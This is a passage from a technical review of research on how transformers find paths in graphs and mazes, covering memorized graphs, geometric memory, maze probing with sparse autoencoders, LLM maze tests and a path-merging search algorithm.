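Khona and colleagues then trained models on pairs of nodes fewer than Δ layers apart in the layered graph and tested them on pairs at least Δ layers apart. Stepwise inference outperformed direct inference by more when Δ was smaller. Suppose training covers pairs up to two layers apart and the question joins layer 1 to layer 5. The direct model must label a pair farther apart than any it trained on. The stepwise model writes a node in layer 2 and then one in layer 3, which is two layers from the goal, a distance covered in training. They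 found that the paths the model wrote combined pieces of different training paths.

However, the training paths still don't support the first moves. After its start, a training path to a goal contains only nodes at most Δ − 2 steps from that goal. A test start is at least Δ steps away, so neither it nor any of its neighbours is among those nodes. By the degree test that Wang and colleagues used, every pair in this experiment has degree 2 or more, and their own models did badly on such pairs.

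Part of the stepwise model's lead may come from its training data rather than from writing out nodes at test time. The line `goal 4 1 2 3 4 path` shows that nodes 2 and 3 also lead to node 4, while `goal 4 1 path` shows only that node 1 does. In the direct format, a single edge also looks the same as any longer connection. The stepwise model therefore gets much more information about the graph during training, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Prystawski and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the same model both ways.

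### Example paths in the prompt

In a further experiment by Khona and colleagues, the model memorizes ten random graphs of 100 nodes each. Each problem joins several of these graphs into a chain, with one linking edge from the end of each graph to the beginning of the next. The prompt contains example paths, each crossing one linking edge, and then names a start in the first graph and a goal in the last. To reach the goal, the model has to take the linking edges from the example paths and fill in everything else from memory.

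Training used 35 of the 45 possible pairings of subgraphs, and the test used the other ten. A path counted as correct only if it ended at the goal and used every linking edge that the examples had shown. The model handled the new orders well on chains with up to four subgraphs between the first and the last, the longest in its training data, and failed on longer ones. The researchers expect large language models to fail in the same way on chains of reasoning longer than those they trained on, but did not test one.

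The model still reached the goal when given two conflicting chains that shared a first and last subgraph but differed in the middle, and it strongly favoured the chain that came first in the prompt. Attention maps suggest that the model treats the nodes on linking edges as intermediate goals, which would break one long path into several short ones. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

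### Which errors disappear first, and which paths the model writes

On the single graph without example paths, the model can write a path that includes a nonexistent edge or ends at a node other than the goal. Over three training runs, Khona and colleagues found that the nonexistent edges disappeared first, and that the model began to reach the goal more reliably only from around the 200th training step.

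We would expect this order if the model has to learn both which nodes share an edge and which nodes lead to which goals. The moves out of one node are spread over its few neighbours, about five in the random graph, while the moves towards one goal are spread over every node on the way to it, which may be a hundred or more. Each edge therefore appears in training far more often than each combination of node and goal.

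Next they fixed one start and goal and asked the model for a path 3,000 times at different temperatures. The temperature divides the model's scores before the softmax. At 0 the model always outputs the top-scoring node, and higher values give the other nodes a better chance. As the temperature rose, the model produced more distinct paths, but a smaller share of them were valid. The number of distinct valid paths was highest at an intermediate temperature, because the model repeats the same few paths at low temperatures and uses edges that don't exist at high ones.

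On the random graph, the generated paths were also shorter on average than the real paths between the same nodes. A model that simply reproduced its training data would probably not do this, because the data contained every path between the chosen pairs, including long ones. The comparison shows only that the generated paths are shorter than average, though the paper describes this as a preference for the shortest path. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that models trained on shortest paths of three to five edges produced correct paths of more than ten. It suggests that such models favour probable paths, which need not be the shortest.

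### The algorithm inside a one-layer model

To find out how the model chooses each node, Khona and colleagues started from what an ideal predictor would do. The best next node depends only on the current node and the goal, and Bayes' rule splits its probability into three parts:

log P(next | current, goal) = log P(goal | next, current) + log P(next, current) − log P(goal, current)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the choice. The middle term rules out every node that has no edge from the current one and is the same for all its neighbours. The choice among neighbours therefore depends on the first term, which measures how likely the goal is from each candidate. If that probability falls with distance, the best move is to the neighbour nearest the goal.

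They then trained a network with one attention head and no feed-forward part. Its attention went mostly to the goal and the current node, which suggested a simple procedure:

1. Multiply the goal's embedding (the vector that stands for its token) by the head's value matrix to get v_goal, and do the same with the current node to get v_current.
2. Add the two vectors.
3. Take the inner product of the sum with the embedding e of every node.
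4. Output the node with the largest inner product, make it the current node, and repeat.

The score of node k is therefore

score(k) = e_k · v_goal + e_k · v_current

In the example graph, if the current node is 1 and the goal is 4, the v_current term should be high for node 1's two neighbours, nodes 2 and 5. The v_goal term should be higher for node 2, which leads to node 4, than for node 5, which doesn't. Node 3 is closer to the goal than node 2, but it has no edge from node 1, so its v_current term is low.

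On 500 held-out pairs, the procedure was right 99.8 per cent of the time, against 99.6 per cent for the full network. On 2,000 held-out pairs, more than 75 per cent of the procedure's paths were identical to the network's. The inner product of v_goal with a node's embedding fell as the node's average path length to the goal rose. This accounts for the short paths, because the nearer of two neighbours that both lead to the goal usually gets the higher score.

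The simplified model of Wang and colleagues also adds two table entries, but each of its entries is a separate number, while here all the entries are computed from the same node vectors. For 200 nodes, each table has 40,000 entries. Khona and colleagues found that their one-layer models improved abruptly once the embeddings had about 20 dimensions, and then generalized to all held-out pairs. Embeddings and a value matrix of that size contain only 4,400 numbers, so the table entries cannot vary independently, and learning one connection changes the scores of others.

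Because the algorithm adds two scores, a node close to the goal could also get the highest total without having an edge from the current node, if the v_goal term grew too large. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) describes errors of this kind in six-layer models trained on paths from one graph. Their accuracy became nearly perfect, then fell steadily with further training as the models increasingly predicted nodes several edges away as the next step. An overly large goal term might explain this, but the algorithm above comes from a one-layer network and may not describe deeper ones.

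### A star graph with 50,000 nodes

In these experiments, the model could have pieced its answers together from overlapping training paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed that possibility. They had a model memorise a single star graph with thousands of separate chains. Given only the end node of a chain, the model was trained to write the path to it from the centre. It practised on 75 per cent of the chains, and for the rest it saw only individual edges, as pairs of nodes in both directions. The main network had 12 layers and vectors of 384 entries, and the prompt included a few filler tokens, which sped up learning.

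On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the unseen chains was as high as 100 per cent. Guessing the first move would succeed once in several thousand tries. The result held when the model was trained on only the first move of the path task, so it could not have learned how to begin from the later nodes of the path.

If the model stores the graph as a table of edges, the first move should be very hard to learn. To find it, the model must look up the node before the end of the chain, then the node before that, and so on back to the centre, all before writing anything. Training corrects only the final result, and a network that gets only some of the lookups right scores no better than one that gets none right, so the gradient gives little guidance. The amount of training needed should therefore grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this as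 an intuition, because the existing proofs of hardness cover worst cases and not this function. To test it, they froze the node embeddings at random values, which forces the network to store the edges as a table in its other weights. This model still had not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

With trainable embeddings, the model can arrange the vectors of nodes in the same chain to point in similar directions. The first move then only requires choosing the centre's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the end node's. This resembles the one-layer network's algorithm, with one term for the available neighbours and one for closeness to the goal.

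The researchers found that each end node's vector was closer to the vector of the first node in its own chain than to those of the first nodes in other chains, even for chains whose paths the model had never seen. The pattern remained when the model trained on edges alone. Such a model could then learn the path task to a high accuracy, but only briefly before further training damaged what it had memorized. The researchers call this kind of storage geometric memory, and they call storage in a plain table associative memory. Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention, also developed geometric memory, so attention is not the cause.

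### How edges alone can give distances

It may seem odd that single edges can teach a model which distant nodes belong together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain it through the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. A symmetric table splits into a sum of simple patterns, one for each eigenvector, and the corresponding eigenvalue sets the strength of each. Take three nodes in a row, a–b–c, with edges in both directions. The adjacency matrix has two patterns, of strength √2 and −√2:

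```
      adjacency        positive pattern     negative pattern
      a  b  c          a     b     c        a      b      c
a     0  1  0          0.35  0.50  0.35    -0.35   0.50  -0.35
b     1  0  1          0.50  0.71  0.50     0.50  -0.71   0.50
c     0  1  0          0.35  0.50  0.35    -0.35   0.50  -0.35
```

Together the two patterns reproduce the edges exactly, with no edge between a and c. The positive pattern alone gives a and c a score of 0.35, although no training example contains both. If the graph also had a separate chain d–e–f, the score between a and f would be 0. A model that keeps mostly the strong positive patterns therefore ends up with vectors that group nodes by chain.

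The simplest network the researchers studied has one set of node vectors and scores each pair of nodes by their inner product. It learned mostly these strong patterns, even when the vectors had more entries than the graph had nodes. Transformers showed similar but less orderly arrangements, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

Why a transformer should arrange its vectors this way remains unexplained. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations that seem natural, and each ran into contrary evidence:

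| Possible explanation | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|
| The path task requires it | It also appears in models trained only on edges |
| The network has no room for a table | On small graphs, the same networks fit all the edges with frozen vectors, and the geometry also appears without weight decay or dropout |
| Gradient descent finds a table more slowly | On small graphs, a wide network stores a table in two training steps, while the geometry takes a hundred or more |
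| The geometry is more compact | On sparse graphs, a table takes at most about twice as much space |

The last argument is informal, and the researchers allow that a subtler measure of complexity might still explain the geometry. Whether the geometry appears also depends on the training setup. On a small ring-shaped graph, larger initial embeddings combined with a low learning rate produced a pure table, while a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay brought the geometry back.

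### Why did these models join paths when ALPINE's did not?

On pairs that require joining pieces of training paths, the models of Wang and colleagues lost accuracy, while the other two groups report success.

| | Wang and colleagues | Khona and colleagues | Noroozizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | random, 100 to 500 nodes | random or layered, 200 nodes | star, up to 50,000 nodes and more |
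| Paths in training | 20 random paths for each of half the connected pairs | every path for 20 per cent of the connected pairs | the one path for each of 75 per cent of the chains |
| Single edges in training | all, forwards only | all, forwards only | all, in both directions |
| Scoring | whole path, split by degree | yes or no; whole paths in the one-layer test | whole path or first move |

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models in *ALPINE* failed because they trained only on paths and never memorized the edges. But the training data included every edge as a path of length one, and the models learned them. Missing edges therefore cannot explain the failure, though the edges' form or direction may matter.

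Edge direction matters on the large star. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' model failed to write the paths when given only forward edges or only backward edges. A model trained on forward edges in the manner of Wang and colleagues would presumably fail there too. On small graphs, forward edges alone produced the geometry, so the effect may depend on size, or backward edges may be needed to retrieve a geometry that already exists.

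The 99.6 per cent in the one-layer test by Khona and colleagues may be weak evidence that the model can join paths. They included every path between the training pairs, so a node k counts as seen on the way to goal t if any training start for t leads to k. With 20 per cent of the pairs in training, a node that 20 others lead to would be unseen for a given goal only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 20). If the one-layer test used this split, nearly all its test pairs had degree 0 or 1, where the models of Wang and colleagues also did well. The layered-graph test with limited path lengths does test joining, but its scores depend only on the final yes or no. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* reports correct paths of more than ten edges, which must join several training paths, but it does not report how often paths of that length are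 correct.

The star-graph model with frozen embeddings was nearly as limited as the simplified model in *ALPINE*, which can store only a table, and it also failed. The full-size models of Wang and colleagues could adjust their node vectors, so they did not have this limit, but they still did badly on pairs of degree 2 and above.

For those, the shape of the graph is the most plausible remaining difference, though no experiment has isolated it. A star graph divides into separate groups, one for each chain, and a path through it requires only one choice. In a random graph, a node has several outgoing edges, groups overlap, and the model has to choose correctly at every step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried a harder star in which every node before the end of a chain branches in two. Accuracy remained above chance, but the task became much harder when the test branches shared no first node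 with the training paths.

The models also differ in size and training time. The star-graph models had 12 layers and trained for up to 50,000 passes through the data, although accuracy began to rise after a couple of thousand. Those in *ALPINE* had at most six layers. Zhong and colleagues found that adding layers or widening the vectors barely helped on pairs of degree 2, so size alone is an unlikely cause. Training models on the random graphs of Wang and colleagues, with edges given in both directions, and scoring them by degree would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data and how much from the graph.

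## Does a model build an internal map of a maze it is shown?

A maze is a graph on a grid. Each cell is a node, and an edge joins two neighbouring cells with no wall between them. Researchers who train transformers on mazes put a new maze in every prompt. Several groups have looked inside these models for a map, meaning an internal record of the maze's connections that the model uses to choose its path.

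### How a maze becomes text

Most of these experiments use software that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. Each cell has its own token, such as `(1,2)` for row 1 and column 2, counting from 0. Take this 3×3 maze:

```
(0,0)---(0,1)---(0,2)
  |               |
(1,0)---(1,1)   (1,2)
  |               |
(2,0)---(2,1)   (2,2)
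```

The prompt lists the connections in random order, then names the start and the goal. With plain words for the markers, a question about this maze would be

`(1,0) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,2) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (1,0) ↔ (2,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ; start (1,1) goal (1,2) path`

and the right answer is `(1,1) (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2)`. Every connection takes up four tokens, the last of which is a semicolon.

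The software usually carves a maze by walking at random to unvisited cells and backing up when it gets stuck. This leaves no loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells. A 6×6 maze of this kind has 35 connections.

The grid layout is the same in every maze. Cell (1,1) is next to (1,2) whether or not a wall separates them, so a model can memorize the layout and needs the prompt only to locate the walls. The trained models learn some of the layout, since cells close together on the grid tend to have similar embeddings.

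### Reading the whole maze from one vector

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a range of models by next-token prediction and studied two closely. They trained Jirpy on mazes with forks and Hallway only on corridors without forks. The scores are for new 6×6 mazes with forks.

| | Jirpy | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9.6 million | 1.2 million |
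| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Path exactly right | 82.4 per cent | 24.2 per cent |
| Path crosses no wall | 84.0 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| Path ends at the goal | 99.2 per cent | 94.5 per cent |

Both models nearly always ended at the goal, but often by going through a wall. Even Jirpy did this in about 15 per cent of mazes.

The researchers looked for a map in the residual-stream vector of the prompt's last token, which marks the start of the answer. They trained a separate linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether that side had a wall. In Jirpy, the probes worked best at layer 2, where they could reconstruct most of a maze from that one vector. Among the models that solved mazes well and had a readable map, probe accuracy was above 90 per cent, and it peaked at layer 2 in four out of five cases and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes poorly, it never exceeded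 80 per cent.

The outer walls are always there, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. On a 6×6 maze without loops, a rule that always predicts a wall at the border and an opening everywhere else is right for 65 per cent of the sides without reading the maze. So 80 per cent is a fairly weak result and 90 per cent a good one.

Jirpy's map became more accurate during training at about the same time as its answers improved. That suggests a link, but some other models solved mazes well without any map that the probes could read. Hallway never formed a clear map. The researchers attribute this to the fact that following a corridor doesn't require one, but Hallway was also much smaller than Jirpy, and its training loss covered the whole sequence, including the random list of connections, while Jirpy's covered only the path.

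They also measured how much each attention head in Hallway pushed the output towards the correct next cell. One head in the last layer, which they named an adjacency head, attended mainly to cells one open step from the current cell and largely ignored neighbours behind a wall. Hallway has no clear map, so this head offers no evidence about how a model would use one. In the published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), they describe the evidence for such heads as preliminary.

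### Separator tokens as stores of edges

The vector at the end of the prompt might be a by-product that no later computation needs. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, therefore looked at how the model first takes in each connection. They studied two six-layer models with about 19 million parameters each:

- Stan, which learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt, solved 96.6 per cent of mazes.
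- Terry, which uses rotary encoding, where attention depends on the distance between tokens, solved 94.3 per cent.

In the first layer of both models, some heads move information from the cells into the semicolon that follows them. From a semicolon, the two cells of its connection are one and three tokens back, and the heads attend to exactly those places. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, and all four of Terry's. Stan's heads divide the work like the colours of a chessboard. One mostly fetches cells whose row and column add up to an even number, and the other two mostly fetch the odd ones. Neighbouring cells always differ in this respect, so between them the heads collect both ends of any connection. After about 25 connections, though, Stan's heads shift to the cells of the previous connection, so a semicolon late in the list no longer stores the edge just before it. (Two-layer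 models trained on shortest paths also gather each edge into one token.)

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to see what information the semicolons contain. This is a second, small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. A penalty on using many features at once pushes it to find separate directions for separate facts. The researchers trained one on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the original vectors with the rebuilt ones left the models' answers unchanged.

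Decision trees, trained on 10,000 examples per connection, then identified the features that signal a given connection. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, a general feature that appears for every connection and one specific to that connection. Once the general feature is removed, Stan's specific features closely match the directions that the first-layer heads write. Replacing a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes lacking the connection weakened the matching feature, so the heads help to produce these features.

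### Changing the map to change the path

In the 3×3 example, a wall separates (1,1) from (1,2), and the path between them takes five steps. If the model relies on its connection features, switching on the one for (1,1) ↔ (1,2) should make it answer `(1,1) (1,2)`, even though the prompt still describes the wall.

Spies and colleagues did this for each connection, using 200 mazes that the model had solved. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made each change at every semicolon, because a connection that isn't in the prompt has no semicolon of its own. They counted an intervention as a success if the model then acted as though the maze had changed.

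Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35 per cent of cases and removals never did, but the failed removals are not evidence about Stan's map. In a maze without loops, cutting a connection on the path leaves no path, so the prompt must contain an extra connection for the researchers to remove. Stan fails on any prompt with more connections than it saw in training, because it has no learned vectors for the extra positions. The evidence for a real difference between adding and removing therefore comes from Terry.

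The researchers suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The method could also explain why adding a feature and removing one have different effects. An added feature appears at dozens of semicolons, while a real connection appears at only one, so the additions may be much stronger than anything the model normally receives. After a removal, the two cells and the arrow between them are still in the prompt, and later layers may read the connection from there.

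The successful additions show that later layers use the connection features to choose a path, which the probes could not show. Stan's 35 per cent also shows that those layers can handle more connections than Stan can process as text. Earlier attempts to steer maze models along probe directions failed. Spies and colleagues think this is because a single direction in a model like Stan mixes the specific feature with the general one, so pushing along it disturbs both.

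The interventions are evidence that the model builds a limited map of the maze. Each semicolon stores one edge, so together the semicolons hold the maze's adjacency matrix, but they don't record which cells lead to the goal. Probes can decode the whole maze from the vector at the end of the prompt, but no comparable intervention has shown that the model uses this information.

### From the map to a path

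In the example, a model that starts at (1,1) soon reaches (1,0), where it can go to (0,0) or (2,0). Both are open, so a list of connections, or a head that picks out open neighbours, isn't enough to choose between them. The model also needs a way to identify (0,0) as the cell that leads to the goal, and neither study found the mechanism. Jirpy's scores suggest that this is the hard part. On 6×6 mazes with forks, it chose the first step correctly 86.7 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for a random step along the path. Neither study tested whether deeper layers build up sets of reachable cells, as transformers do on some other graphs. Research on Sudoku has got further. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) traces an internal representation of the board to a circuit that makes decisions.

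A model can also find paths without a clear map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 4×4 grids without walls. The nodes had random names, so the model had to infer the layout from a walk such as `aq EAST px SOUTH …`. One version learned only to continue random walks, and another learned to write shortest paths after reading a walk that visits every node.

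The random-walk model formed the better map. By layer 8 of 12, a linear probe could recover each node's coordinates almost exactly. The researchers erased the vectors of all the earlier direction words and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Accuracy was near zero when they erased the vectors in the early layers and 100 per cent from layer 8 on, so by then the model had stored its position elsewhere. The shortest-path model still needed the direction words at every layer. It was perfect on its own task but scored 3.6 per cent on paths straight across a 5×5 grid. The random-walk model never had to plan a route, so the experiment doesn't show how a model uses a map to find a path. The researchers also don't explain the middle layers.

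### Large language models given mazes as text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave text mazes to four commercial models, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. Each maze came either as a list of connections or as a grid drawn in characters, with `#` for a wall and `.` for open space. The researchers reasoned that a model with a real map should do about equally well on both. They used 50 mazes of each size, and an answer had to match the reference path exactly. These are the percentages when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

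| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 drawn | 7×7 list | 7×7 drawn | 9×9 list | 9×9 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

When the models were not asked to reason, accuracy on the 5×5 lists dropped to 8 per cent for Gemini, 0 per cent for Claude and 14 per cent for DeepSeek, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about a third. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use methods tied to one format instead of a robust map.

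The scores on drawn grids look odd, however. At 7×7, Gemini and GPT-5-mini scored between 14 and 16 per cent whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, although their scores on the lists differ greatly. The format or the scoring may be lowering all of these scores. In the paper's sample grid, walls block every way into the goal. The mazes also contain loops, so a path that is as short as the reference but different from it would count as wrong.

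In a second test, the models answered four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly worked out the answer from scratch, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis. A model that redoes the work in writing may still have a map, and Li and colleagues say their evidence is about behaviour only. Newer models also search in writing. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that models shown a picture of a maze turn it into a text grid and then trace paths step by step. In its tests, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting solved only 4 of the 10 hardest 20×20 mazes.

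Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had it cross a text grid one move at a time, and trained probes to predict each cell's contents from the model's vectors at the end of the prompt. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7 per cent of cells, and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. The neural network probe usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it often missed walls. After the model had written out its reasoning, probe accuracy across all grid sizes fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

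Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the probes as a sign that the model stores its map in a non-linear form. But their linear probe took a cell's coordinates as two extra inputs and could only compute weighted sums, so within one maze the cells it labelled as any one type had to form a single convex region. Walls in a maze don't form such a region, so this probe would have failed no matter how the model stored them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate probe for every wall.

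In a preliminary patching test, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal vectors with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the vectors at all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing them at all layers for the grid tokens is almost the same as editing the prompt.

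## How does a transformer search a graph it sees only in the prompt?

The maze studies show where a model stores each connection, but not how it joins the connections into a route. Saparov and colleagues studied this step in models that read a new directed acyclic graph in every prompt and output the next node on the way to the goal. They concluded that the model builds a set of reachable nodes for each node in the prompt, and that every layer enlarges these sets by merging them, a process they call path merging.

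### Sets that can double in reach at every layer

In a chain of nine nodes, each with an edge to the next, a network that followed one edge per layer would need eight layers to determine whether node 9 is reachable from node 1. Path merging needs four, because all the nodes build their sets of reachable nodes at the same time and node 1 can use the sets the others have already built.

Before the first layer, each node's vector identifies only that node. In every layer, attention copies into a node the vector of another node at the far edge of its set, and the node then holds both sets. For node 1 this gives:

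| Layer | Set at node 1 before | Node 1 copies from | Set held there | Set at node 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | node 2 | {2} | {1, 2} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | node 2 | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | node 3 | {3, 4, 5} | {1, …, 5} |
| 4 | {1, …, 5} | node 5 | {5, …, 9} | {1, …, 9} |

Node 5 goes through the same stages. It holds {5, 6} after layer 1, {5, 6, 7} after layer 2 and {5, …, 9} after layer 3, and node 1 copies that last set in layer 4. Node 1's reach is therefore 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4.

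An attention head can find the token to copy from in two ways. In the first layer, it can go by position, because the prompt writes each edge as two neighbouring tokens, such as `1 2`. In later layers, it can look for a token whose set of nodes overlaps with the current token's. For example, after layer 1, the 1 in `1 2` and the 2 in `2 3` both hold node 2, so copying from the second token adds node 3 to the first.

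A chain is easier to search because each set has only one farthest node. In the example graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6, node 1's set includes two neighbours after the first layer and must grow through both. A head can split its attention between them. Node 1 also appears twice in the prompt, in `1 2` and in `1 5`, so each of its tokens could follow one branch.

Once the sets are large enough, the model can use them to choose the next node. After two layers in the small graph, node 2 holds {2, 3, 4} and node 5 holds {5, 6}. If the goal is node 4, the next node is 2, because only node 2's set contains the goal. Each node can instead hold the nodes that lead to it. In that case node 4 holds {1, 2, 3, 4}, and node 2 is the only neighbour of node 1 in that set. A forward set is one row of the reachability matrix, and a backward set is one column. The models in *ALPINE* learned such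 a matrix for one graph during training, whereas a path-merging model computes a new one for each prompt.

### The network

The analysed models have six layers with one attention head each. Their input holds up to 128 tokens, enough for a graph of up to 41 nodes. Each edge takes three tokens (a marker and two nodes). The start and goal nodes follow the edges, and the last token repeats the start. The model's answer comes from the vector of this last token.

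Saparov and colleagues designed the network to be easier to analyze. They used one-hot codes, in which each node number and each position has its own entry in the vector, set to 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. Two sets can then be combined by adding their vectors. They also left out the causal mask, so each token can read later tokens as well as earlier ones. The paper gives the hidden size as 16, but one-hot codes for 128 positions and 41 nodes need 169 entries, so the vectors passed between layers must be considerably longer than 16 entries.

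Three trained models matter here, and they differ only in their training graphs:

- The 20-step model saw every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often, in graphs built so that simple rules of thumb don't work. Twenty is the largest lookahead that fits in the input.
- The 12-step model saw the same kind of graph, with lookaheads up to 12.
- The random-graph model saw random acyclic graphs, in which long lookaheads almost never occur.

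The 20-step model was at least 96 per cent accurate at every lookahead, so it was a good candidate for containing a real search algorithm.

### Rebuilding the computation for one input

In a network with one head per layer, each attention weight controls one possible copy from a token i to a token j. With six layers and 128 tokens, there are 98,304 possible copies for each input. The method finds the few that matter and works out why each happens.

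1. Run the network on the input and save its internal vectors, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, take each attention weight of the last token and set it to zero, then separately raise it to the largest weight in its row and rescale the row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, mark the copy as important.
3. Make the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. Mark a copy if the answer's score falls by more than 0.4, or if the logarithm of an important last-layer weight changes by more than √d/20, where d is the model dimension.
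4. For each important copy, find out which parts of the input it depends on. Replace one node number with an unused one, or blank out the code for one position, and check whether the match between query and key changes by more than √d/10.
5. Work upwards from the first layer and keep only the copies that the earlier ones account for. Then drop every copy that has no chain of such copies leading to the output.

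Step 2 both removes and raises weights because a low weight can also matter. If no copy in the last layer passes the threshold, the method keeps the copies that lower the score most.

Step 4 is a form of activation patching. Suppose the 2 in `2 3` copies from the 3 in `3 4`, and we suspect that the head matches them because both hold node 3. To test this, the researchers replace 3 with 7 throughout the prompt, then take the query from the changed prompt and the key from the original. If both came from the changed prompt, both tokens would hold 7 and still match. If the match drops, the copying token holds node 3 and the head uses it. Taking the key from the changed prompt and the query from the original tests the other token. In both tests, the researchers keep the attention weights of all earlier layers at their original values and keep at zero any feed-forward unit that was zero in the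 original run, so that the test measures only the effect on the layer in question.

Step 5 links these findings. It starts by treating each token as holding information only about its own node number and position. Suppose the 2 in `2 3` reads its right-hand neighbour in layer 1, by position. It then has information about nodes 2 and 3. Suppose that in layer 2 it copies from a token with information about nodes 3 and 4, and the match depends on node 3. Both tokens have information about node 3, so the method accepts the copy, and the 2 now has information about nodes 2, 3 and 4. If the match depended on node 6, which neither token has information about, the method would reject the copy as unexplained. The accepted copies form a tree for that one input, from the prompt to the answer.

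The steps so far require no assumption about which algorithm the model uses, which is an advantage over reading attention maps, where it is easy to see the pattern one expects. However, the number of reruns grows with the square of the input length, which restricts the method to small networks.

### How often the algorithm turned up

To test for path merging, Saparov and colleagues kept only the copies in each tree that merge two sets or that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer.

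They examined 100 unseen random acyclic graphs and 100 graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19, or 2,000 inputs in all, for each model. An untrained network served as a control. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Explained, random graphs | Explained, lookahead 1 to 19 | Maximal merges, lookahead 1 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step | 97 | 92 to 99 | 69 to 86 |
| 12-step | 100 | 76 to 100 | 65 to 80 |
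| Random-graph | 99 | 43 to 100 | 15 to 63 |
| Untrained | 5 | 0 to 5 | |

For the 20-step model, the method finds path merging in nearly every input, however long the search. In the untrained network used as a control, it almost never finds a complete series of merges, so the method does not detect merging in just any network.

The distances between merging nodes are more specific evidence. In the nine-node chain, node 1 copies from nodes at distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4 steps in the four layers. Saparov and colleagues measured the distances for merges between nodes on the path from start to goal in 100 graphs with lookahead 9. In the first four layers of the 20-step model, the usual distances were 1, 1, 2 and 4, as doubling requires. The rule for recognizing a merge does not require these distances, so they are separate evidence of doubling.

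That model copied from nodes closer to the start, so each node's set runs backwards and holds the nodes that lead to it. In the 12-step model, the first and fourth layers mostly worked backwards, and the second and third mostly forwards. The researchers suggest that the direction depends on the random starting weights, but with only one model of each kind, the difference could equally come from the training graphs.

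### Why the 12-step model fails beyond 14

Six layers of perfect doubling would reach 32 steps, more than any graph in these experiments requires. A model that had learned to double at every layer would therefore have no particular difficulty with lookaheads it had never seen. The 12-step model handled 13 and 14 and then broke down:

| Lookahead | Accuracy | Explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|
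| 12 | 100 | 99 | 74 |
| 13 | 99 | 100 | 77 |
| 14 | 96 | 97 | 78 |
| 15 | 84 | 95 | 79 |
| 16 | 67 | 92 | 79 |
| 17 | 53 | 87 | 80 |
| 18 | 53 | 86 | 80 |
| 19 | 50 | 84 | 78 |

At lookaheads of 14 or more, a 41-node graph has room for only two full-length chains from the start node, so guessing between them is right about half the time. By lookahead 17, the model does no better than guessing.

Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the merges. They call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In layer 2 of the nine-node chain, node 1 holds {1, 2}. Copying from a token of node 2 that holds {2, 3} is a maximal merge and adds node 3, while copying from one that holds only {2} is not maximal and adds nothing.

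Smaller shortfalls can also add a layer to the search. Suppose that in layer 3, node 1 joins its set {1, 2, 3} with node 3's set, which is {3, 4} because it still lacks node 5. Node 1 then reaches only as far as node 4. In layer 4 it can at best copy from node 4, whose set extends to node 8, so node 9 is still missing and the search needs a fifth layer.

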